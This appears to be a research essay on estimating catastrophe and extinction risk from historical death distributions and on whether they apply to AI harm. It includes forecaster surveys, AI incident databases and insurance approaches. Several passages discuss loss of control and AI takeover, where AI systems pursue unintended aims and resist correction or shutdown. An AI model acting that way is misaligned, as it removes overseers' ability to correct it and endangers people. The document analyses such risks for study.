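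Grilo got different results for epidemics when he applied the method to the data of Marani and colleagues, extended to cover 1500 to 2023. As the fit moved to deadlier years, the estimated annual probability of extinction fell to 0.02%, rose to 0.08%, and fell again to about one in a million. It became astronomically low only when the fit used the two worst years alone. Grilo concluded that past data do not rule out an epidemic that kills everyone.

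The difference comes largely from six years in the 16th century, when epidemics devastated the Americas. In Grilo's figures, epidemics kill 10% of humanity in each of 1519 and 1520, and about 7% in each year from 1545 to 1548. These deaths add up to about half the world's population, or roughly 240 million people, far more than most estimates of how many lived in the Americas before Columbus. The totals are so high because Grilo applies a correction for missing deaths, borrowed from the conflict data, that multiplies the toll of 1520 by about 16. A correction that large may be reasonable for forgotten outbreaks, but not for these epidemics, which are among the most famous in history.

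Even if the tolls were right, they would be a poor guide to today's risk, because no large population is now isolated from diseases found elsewhere in the world. Grilo's personal guess for a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion a year.

### Whether such a small number can be a belief

Clare accepted that the original 1% was probably too high but thought Grilo's estimate of one in 16 trillion was far too low. Clare argued that a probability that small would take an enormous amount of evidence to overturn, even though nuclear powers confront each other now. Grilo replied that the estimate is a starting point derived from past deaths, not a final belief, and that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities by intuition. The estimate also excludes extinction caused by AI, which Grilo treats as a separate risk.

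Another critic applied the method to asteroids. Two centuries of deaths from asteroid impacts would imply a negligible chance of a billion deaths, although other evidence shows that large asteroids hit the Earth. Grilo answered that the war data come much closer to extinction. In the worst year of the first analysis, war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so the toll would have to be about 330 times higher to cause extinction, whereas asteroid deaths would have to be at least 10 million times higher.

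Human height shows that a curve can fit most of the data well and still fail at the extremes. A normal curve with a mean of 172 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm gives a man about a 1 in 10^18 chance of reaching 242 cm, but several people born since 1980 have been taller. Extreme height often comes from a hormone disorder, a different process from the one that makes most people's heights vary. A fit to the tallest people on record would have avoided this mistake, as Grilo points out, but only because the record already included such people.

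New weapons, like the hormone disorder, could produce extremes that past data would not predict. Grilo objects that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000 without an obvious rise in the share of people killed, and that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since 1962. But no weapon could have killed a large part of humanity within days until the last 55 years of that record. The arsenals of 1962 are also an odd baseline, since nobody used them.

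Clauset, commenting on Grilo's first analysis, called such calculations fun but "not science". He thought they might be useful as thought experiments, but that nobody should believe they were accurate in the extreme tail.

### What a 1% weight does

Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident in Grilo's fit to the 32 worst years, which gives about 9 × 10^−10 a century, and leaves 1% for the power law, which gives 1.7%. The average is

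0.99 × 0.0000000009 + 0.01 × 0.017 = 0.00017,

or about 1 in 5,800. Nearly all of it comes from the model that the forecaster considers very unlikely. To get the average below one in a billion, the weight on the power law would have to be less than about 1 in 170 million.

| Way of combining the two models | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1 in 5,800 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 1 in 940 million |
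| Weighted median | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The choice between the median and the average mattered just as much in Grilo's first analysis. The 100 best fits had a median annual probability of 6 × 10^−14 but an average of 0.13%.

Grilo prefers the median because an average practically ignores the low estimates, and because medians have done better than averages on the forecasting site Metaculus. But the Metaculus result is about combining many forecasters' guesses. If exactly one of several models is true and the weights are real degrees of belief, the rules of probability require the weighted average.

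Grilo's better argument is that a model's weight should depend on what it predicts. A curve that gives an annual extinction risk like Clare's implies that at least 15% of the years in which war killed a tenth of humanity would end in extinction. Clare found this argument compelling and suggested that the original estimate might be ten times too high. It is a good reason to give the power law a weight of 10% or 1%, but hardly a weight of one in 170 million.

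The optimizer's curse is another reason to lower estimates like these. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) explains that when people rank causes by uncertain estimates, random errors help push some causes to the top. The effect is strongest for the causes with the most uncertain estimates. The curse applies to someone who chose to worry about war because it ranked high on such a list, but not to someone who set out to estimate the risk of war alone.

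### What survivors cannot observe

People can never find their own extinction in the historical record. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in the past, and that humans would exist today with probability Q if it happened and with certainty if it didn't. Among worlds with humans in them, the share that had the catastrophe is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 9%, so people who relied on the record would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) calls this factor the anthropic overconfidence parameter, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

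Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby stellar explosions are too low for this reason. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) avoids the problem by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. This implies that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years, though the limit does not apply to wars, which depend on people.

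Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas deny that the record is biased in this way. They treat our survival as ordinary evidence for low risks, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low. The chance of surviving the 80 years since 1945 is 45% if the annual extinction risk was 1% and 99% if it was 0.01%, so survival favours the lower risk by 2.2 to 1. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about the risk would leave the odds unchanged.

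Grilo sides with the critics in practice, rejecting the 5% estimate because it would have given humanity only a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But the estimate can be doubted without settling this dispute, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, and in Grilo's data no year's death toll reached even 1% of humanity.

### Killing the last survivors

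Under a power law for deaths, almost every war that killed at least 99% of humanity would kill everyone, because 7.92 billion deaths is so close to 8 billion. With an α of 0.53, (7.92/8)^0.53 is 0.995, so 99.5% of those wars would also kill the remaining 80 million people.

That is very hard to believe. The survivors would include people on remote islands and farms, far from any target, and the warring states would probably no longer be able to reach them. Killing 99.9% of humanity would still leave 8 million people, perhaps about as many as lived before farming began.

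Under Cirillo and Taleb's smooth cap on deaths, each further tenfold reduction in the number of survivors requires the same increase in the uncapped death toll. Applying the cap to the interstate wars lowers the chance of leaving at most one survivor from 1.7% to about 0.3% a century. But they designed the cap to keep the mean finite, not to describe how survivors die.

Models of particular weapons address that more directly, but they also disagree. For nuclear war, Grilo estimates an annual extinction risk of about 5.5 × 10^−10, roughly 9,000 times lower than the figure Grilo attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Grilo's estimate assumes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if there is too little food, an assumption that can't be tested against any casualty record.

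The last survivors might also die long after the fighting, from a famine, an epidemic or a second war that a larger population would have survived. Estimating that risk requires a model of whether small groups of survivors would recover, and data on past battle deaths contain almost no information about whether they would.

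## Whether the historical distributions apply to harm caused by AI

The historical curves can forecast harm from AI only if that harm arises in much the same way as the deaths in the records. AI could make an existing hazard worse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It could also be a cause in its own right, and the main example is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. The table shows whether each case meets the conditions for reusing an old distribution.

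| Condition | What depends on it | AI worsens an existing hazard | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar generating process | tail exponent | partly met: epidemics still spread from person to person, and wars still escalate | no recorded catastrophe to compare |
| Similar exposure | how many people one event can reach | roughly met for epidemics, less so for cyberattacks as more firms share the same software | unknown |
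| Stable event rate | number of events per year | doubtful, especially for cyberattacks | no past rate, and AI is changing fast |
| Similar upper limit | cap on deaths | same world population, but an engineered pathogen could come closer to killing everyone | world population, with no evidence on how close an event would come |

### Adjusting an old distribution

When AI worsens an existing hazard, a forecaster can keep the old distribution as a baseline and change only the parts that AI affects. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* applies this idea by estimating existing losses from cybercrime, so that companies and governments can decide how large an increase from AI should trigger safety measures.

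Suppose AI multiplies the event rate by r and changes the tail exponent from α to α′. Above the threshold u, the rate of events of size x or more then changes by a factor of

r·(x/u)^(α − α′).

If only the event rate doubles, this factor is 2 at every size, so every small exceedance probability doubles. Large probabilities rise by less (a 43% chance per century becomes 68%). If only α changes, the factor depends on size. The table shows return periods for an invented hazard with an α of 0.7 that kills at least 10,000 people once a decade on average.

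| Deaths | Baseline | Event rate doubled | α lowered to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 50 years | 25 years | 40 years |
| 10 million or more | 1,260 years | 630 years | 630 years |
| 1 billion or more | 32,000 years | 16,000 years | 10,000 years |

Lowering α by 0.1 makes events ten times the threshold 26% more frequent, doubles the frequency of events 1,000 times the threshold, and more than triples the frequency of events 100,000 times the threshold.

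The change in α would also be much harder to notice. If the event rate doubled, about eight events would occur in 40 years instead of four, which is roughly enough to reveal the change. Distinguishing an α of 0.6 from 0.7 by two standard errors would take about 144 events, or more than 1,400 years. Analysts could collect data on that many cyber incidents quickly, but not on that many epidemics or wars.

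### Evidence from biology and cyberattacks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

A trial of this size can easily miss a large effect. If 5% of novices would succeed without AI and 10% with it, the trial would find a significant difference between two equal groups only about one time in five. Yet that effect would double the event rate if the number of attempted attacks depended on how many people had these skills. The models in the trial are also well over a year old.

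Even a precise result would be weak evidence about the tail, because novices are the people least likely to design a pathogen more dangerous than anything in nature. A trial of how much AI helps experts would be more relevant, but it would still measure success at laboratory tasks rather than deaths.

The evidence that the event rate has changed is better for cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate at least seven times that of the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

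If the extra breaches had the same severity distribution as the old ones, the risk of an extremely costly breach would have risen sevenfold too. But if AI mostly helps attackers reach small, poorly defended organisations, the extra breaches would add little to that risk. The British agency's description points towards the second possibility. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

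Annual losses have the same limitation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panel members expect deepfakes and personalised scams to drive the increase. These could add billions in losses through many modest frauds without making any single loss unusually large.

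A catastrophic attack can be far larger than any on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* includes a July 2026 report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid, which would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, and no data exist for any part of the range between the two. If a power law held over that whole range, one in 250 attacks at least as large as the worst on record would be this disruptive with an α of 0.6, one in 630 with an α of 0.7, and one in 10,000 with an α of 1.

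### The case against any reference class

Forecasters have no historical distribution to adjust for loss of control over AI. They would have to choose a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to supply a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no suitable class exists for human extinction caused by AI.

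Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the reliability of a base rate is a matter of degree, and depends on how similar the process behind the past events is to the process behind the new one. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice of reference class is much less clear for political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, and they consider it far less clear still for human extinction caused by AI.

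Others have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these has a bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. These are the main sources of uncertainty, and counting past deaths doesn't reduce either one.

Researchers can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to a catastrophic one, but they have no comparable way to extrapolate from today's AI failures to extinction. Nobody has recorded an impact that killed a large share of humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate the frequency of larger ones from the relationship between energy and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

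Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record shows which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which one is better takes about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

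Those numbers are so large because nearly all the questions concern ordinary events. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events would expect about three to happen, so if none did, that would be significant evidence of overestimation. Overestimating rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but there aren't 300 independent kinds of extinction to ask about, and skill at predicting rare floods might not carry over to AI.

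Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a convincing warning against treating any historical frequency as the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think that the probability is low. They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied under the essay that someone who distrusts all the estimates can't be confident of that either.

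The lack of precedents also doesn't justify an astronomically low estimate of the risk from AI. In his first analysis of war deaths, Grilo estimated that extinction would occur about once every 16 trillion years, but he agrees that such a low risk would not make sense for AI.

### How often new causes have killed millions

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argues that past catastrophes can still constrain what we expect from a new cause, because many earlier dangers were also new when they appeared. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

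Eleven of those 17 have occurred since 1500, or about 0.02 a year. Catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity are about a tenth as frequent, which gives a 5% chance of at least one in 25 years. The rate may be too high for the present, because catastrophes became much rarer after about 1950. The 85 events include nine famines and five wars from the first half of the 20th century, but only one of each from the second half.

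People have invented many new technologies, but none of them caused any of the 17 events. Steinhardt infers that being a new technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate. The risk depends on whether AI shares properties with the things that did kill millions.

Steinhardt also looked for those properties in extinctions of other species. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. The exceptions tend to be newcomers that the prey have not adapted to and that can live on other food. Human hunters fitted this description, and they also coordinated well and used tools. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammal species went extinct, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Steinhardt attributes most of the excess to humans, with climate change as a contributing factor.

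AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, much like a novel pathogen or an invasive species. Developers could also train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than people can. Steinhardt thinks almost no earlier technology combined these properties, so he adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He acknowledges that AI could also reduce the risk, for instance by helping prevent famines.

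The 5% comes from the historical record, but the extra 10% is a personal judgement about how much the similarities matter. The similarities are also incomplete. Unlike an invasive species, which can live without its victims, AI systems still depend on people to make chips and run power stations. That dependence would weaken if robots took over the work.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared many more reference classes to find a starting probability, or prior, that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the classes. The table shows the estimates for a 50-year period. The means give more weight to the items he considers more informative.

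| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Extinction from earlier threatening inventions | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Eight billion deaths from current AI systems | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other suggested extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
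| All classes combined | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

(The geometric mean for current AI systems must be a mistake, since no average can be higher than the highest estimate. It makes little difference, because the class has a low weight.)

The species class gets the most weight, and its estimate depends on which species count as newly capable. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, went extinct soon after humans arrived, so counting only humans gives 50%. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven great ape species have caused no extinctions, so averaging over all eight gives 6.25%. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The extinction data do not settle whether AI is most like humans, great apes or primates in general.

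Estimates based on earlier inventions also depend on how the cases are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate relies on a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a common choice when little is known about a probability. After n inventions without an extinction, the probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1), or about 6% after seven threatening inventions and 0.6% after 81. An analyst who treats all chemical weapons as one invention will therefore find a higher risk than one who lists each gas separately.

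The combined arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean. As with the competing models for wars, the arithmetic mean is appropriate if exactly one class is the right guide. But these classes are loose analogies, and perhaps none is the right guide.

Freitas-Groff's priors for AI control over resources that people now use are much higher, from 5% to 60%, so a forecast of AI "takeover" shouldn't be compared with a forecast of deaths. He answers the objection that people can always propose another reference class by noting that the exercise at least shows what each conclusion depends on. The high estimates depend mainly on the assumption that AI would relate to humans as humans relate to other animals, which is an analogy rather than a measurement.

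### What forecasters expect

For comparison, the table gives median survey forecasts of the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 figures come from a tournament that Hadshar describes. Its participants included superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting mostly short-term political and economic events. The forecasts by AI models come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

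| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The expert figures are lower in 2026, but the two groups of experts contained different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts did. That is a reason to adjust the superforecasters' figures upwards, though forecasters who underestimated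 the speed of AI progress could still be right about the dangers.

Steinhardt's definition is close to the one in the table, and his 25-year period ends around 2050. The 10% he adds for AI is five times the 2026 experts' median for 2050 and twice their median under rapid progress. For catastrophes from any cause, the historical rate is much closer to the experts' forecasts. A rate of 0.002 a year implies about a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2050 and 14% by 2100, compared with expert medians of 4.2% and 10%.

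This agreement partly hides a difference in causes. Subtracting the 5% for AI from the experts' 10% leaves roughly 5% by 2100 for everything else, about a third of the historical rate. This is only a rough guide, because medians don't subtract exactly. The experts seem to expect AI to replace much of the risk that once came from famine, war and disease.

For extinction, the closest match to Freitas-Groff's priors comes from a survey after the 2022 tournament, which asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert gave it 6%. Without that assumption, the medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2% in the same two groups. All four numbers fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, but a range that wide would include almost any forecast people take seriously.

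Many better-known figures measure something else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the question had no end date and also counted permanent, severe disempowerment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

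Individual estimates can be far above the medians even when the definition is stricter. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is more than five times the expert median for a less extreme outcome by 2050. Harford compares such figures to making up a number. They do make disagreements visible, but they are still judgements rather than base rates, however precisely they are worded.

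The 2026 panel's forecasts for smaller harms show that its members rely little on a curve like those for wars. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many deaths as 50, yet the expected number of events falls only about 48-fold, from 0.97 to 0.02. A single power law through both points would have an α of 0.23, well below the 0.53 for interstate wars. Counting only deaths would lower α further, because some of the smaller events would no longer qualify. The most natural explanation is that the experts expect the worst AI catastrophes to come from a different process than the smaller ones.

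## Estimating a severity distribution from AI incidents and models

If the worst AI catastrophes would come from a different process than past wars and epidemics, the obvious data for estimating their severity distribution is the record of harm caused by AI. That record is already long, but most entries lack a death toll or dollar loss, so they can't be used to fit the distribution's tail.

### What the incident databases contain

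The AI Incident Database is a public list of harms and near misses involving AI, which contributors compile mostly from news reports. Researchers at MIT classify and rate the same incidents in their AI Incident Tracker. On 10 June 2026 the tracker held 1,498 incidents, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). Malicious use accounted for 567 of them, and failures or limitations of AI systems accounted for 314.

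The tracker covers ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. For each kind, an incident gets separate ratings from 0 to 5 for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5.

### Why severity ratings can't give a tail exponent

A rating of 5 is worse than a rating of 4, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse, and the tail exponent depends on exactly that. Suppose N₁ incidents reach one rating and N₂ reach a higher one, where losses start r times higher. If losses follow a power law between the two,

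α = ln(N₁/N₂) / ln r.

If 100 incidents have a rating of at least 4 and 10 have a rating of 5, α is 2.1 when r is 3, 1 when r is 10, and 0.5 when r is 100. The same ratings are therefore compatible with either a finite or an infinite mean.

Stating the limits of each level would help only if the levels were narrow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with one level running from about 100 deaths to 1 million. The top level has no upper limit, so counting the incidents in it doesn't show how quickly the tail falls above the level's lower limit.

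The ratings are also inconsistent. Curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently, according to research cited in *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). The paper favors ranking harms over scoring them precisely, which is sensible for setting priorities but doesn't measure how large each harm is.

Giudici and colleagues summarise the ratings with a version of the Gini index that measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five positive ratings. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm has the highest score, 0.461, because nearly all incidents have the lowest positive rating for it. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high-scoring categories may deserve a closer look, but a high score doesn't show that the harm is severe.

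### How press coverage distorts the record

An incident has to pass four filters to enter a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each filter lets through half of the incidents that reach it, the database contains one in 16. If growing press interest then doubles the share of recognised incidents that people report, the recorded rate doubles too, even if the true rate is unchanged.

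News coverage also distorts the apparent distribution of sizes. If a harm ten times larger is three times as likely to get into the news, the apparent α falls by log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. A true α of 1.2 would then look like 0.72, which implies an infinite mean when the true mean is finite. The distortion stops above the size at which the press reports every incident, but nobody knows what that size is for AI.

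Other biases can hide large harms. Companies may keep big losses private, and governments sometimes suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. Databases may also list related events separately, which causes the same problem as splitting one war into several.

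Company filings don't supply the missing data on incident severity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with company filings to the US financial regulator, but has no data on what the incidents cost. The EU's AI Act may provide a better source. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the Act requires providers of AI with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Those reports would be most useful for fitting the tail of a severity distribution if they included deaths and losses.

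### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed. The AI was Maven, a targeting system from Palantir.

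Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

The strike on an Iranian school would be hard to classify in a database that relies on news reports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* both relay Bloomberg's report. Their headlines present AI as the cause, but the articles themselves list it as one of several causes.

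The choice matters a great deal for a list of AI harms but hardly at all for a war dataset, which would add the deaths to the total for the whole war. If the list has 20 fatal incidents and an α of 1.33 above a threshold of one death, adding one incident with 150 deaths lowers α to 1.05. A forecaster who included it and then added the risk from AI to the risk from war would count the same deaths twice.

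A much broader count could also attribute every death from AI-assisted strikes to AI. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so this count would include a large part of the war's death toll. Requiring AI to be the only cause would exclude even Minab.

Another approach is to ask whether more people died than would have died without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced harm. But the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the technology, so the increase alone doesn't show how many deaths AI caused.

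### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses per incident

Insurers need loss distributions to set prices, and some have begun to look for an AI loss distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a study led by an AI insurance company, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index combines the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts they banned.

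From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of this calculation that left out one or two data series. However, the improvement was much smaller at OpenAI, where moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while the number of messages grew 5.8-fold.

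The risk of a catastrophe depends on the number of incidents per year, not the number per message. The yearly number can rise while the number per message falls, and the incident index rose 3.8-fold in two years.

Losses per incident seem to be rising. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some lawsuits over deaths could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

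These are selected examples, and some are claims not tested in court. The largest loss would also tend to grow if the number of incidents rose but their severity distribution stayed the same. With 3.8 times as many incidents, it would typically be 3.8 times larger if α is 1 and 14 times larger if α is 0.5. The rise from one refund to tens of millions is much larger, but a few famous cases aren't enough to estimate how far the whole distribution has shifted.

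Trout and colleagues warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers do little to control the largest ones. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. More capable models can also do more damage in a single incident. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If the tail were heavy enough, insurers could no longer protect themselves by spreading the risk over more customers.

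Dependence on the same few providers can produce a power-law tail in losses only if failures vary widely in size, with some defects confined to one product and others spreading through thousands of firms. If every failure hit all of a provider's customers and cost each of them about the same, total losses would cluster around one very large figure. Trout and colleagues have no loss data to test this, and they acknowledge that the falling ratio is not evidence about how losses are distributed.

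### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Without a record of losses, underwriters can estimate the cost of events that have never happened. A US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar procedure for AI:

1. One team writes a detailed scenario that specifies who acts, what the AI does, and where and when the harm occurs. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.
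2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost on average.
3. The organisers multiply the two numbers, add the result to those for other scenarios and for events that have already happened, and publish the estimates. Then they start again with a new scenario.

An event with a rate of 1 in 500 a year and an average cost of $20 billion adds $40 million a year to the expected loss, as does an event with a rate of 1 in 25 and a cost of $1 billion. The total therefore doesn't show how much of the expected loss comes from rare, severe events, but the separate estimates can. Adding up the rates of all scenarios that cost at least a given amount gives a rough exceedance curve, if the scenarios don't overlap.

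The method assumes that the average cost is finite and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who neglect imagined scenarios underestimate the risk, but they measure the shortfall against their own method's estimate, so the proof doesn't show that the estimate is right. They concede that without an observed catastrophe "there is no reality check".

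### A tipping point as the source of the tail

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from theory. Some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or autonomy, varies randomly. Call it c. Below a critical value c*, the system causes no damage. Above c*, it jumps to a new state and causes damage Y. (Perrier calls this property α, but it is unrelated to the tail exponent.)

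Two versions of the model can give a power-law tail. In one, damage grows without limit as c approaches c* from above, for example as

Y = (c − c*)^−q.

Damage then exceeds y only if c lies between c* and c* + y^(−1/q). The chance of landing in this narrow band is roughly proportional to its width, so the tail exponent is 1/q. (Perrier's equation for this case reverses the inequality, which implies that the probability of extreme damage doesn't fall to zero as y grows.) The result rests on the strong assumption that damage is unlimited right at the tipping point.

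In the other version, damage starts small and grows as c moves further past c*:

Y = (c − c*)^q.

Damage then has a power-law tail only if c has one. If the tail exponent of c is k, the exponent for damage is k/q. Perrier's main example is a case of this, because the system's state grows with the square root of the distance past the tipping point. If damage is the square of the state, it is proportional to that distance and has the same exponent as c. The tipping point then explains why damage begins, but not why its tail is heavy. Perrier presents no data and does not say what c would be in a real AI system.

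### Asking experts for severity ratings

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* relies on judgement instead. In three rounds in late 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk they knew well, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The top level, catastrophic harm, covers a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability the experts assigned to catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the 24 risks.

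| Risk | No additional measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with those measures, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% probability. But these probabilities can't be converted into a distribution of death tolls, because each one combines deaths, financial losses and harm to institutions. They also may not describe single events. The researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, summed over many incidents. The change also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a severity level.

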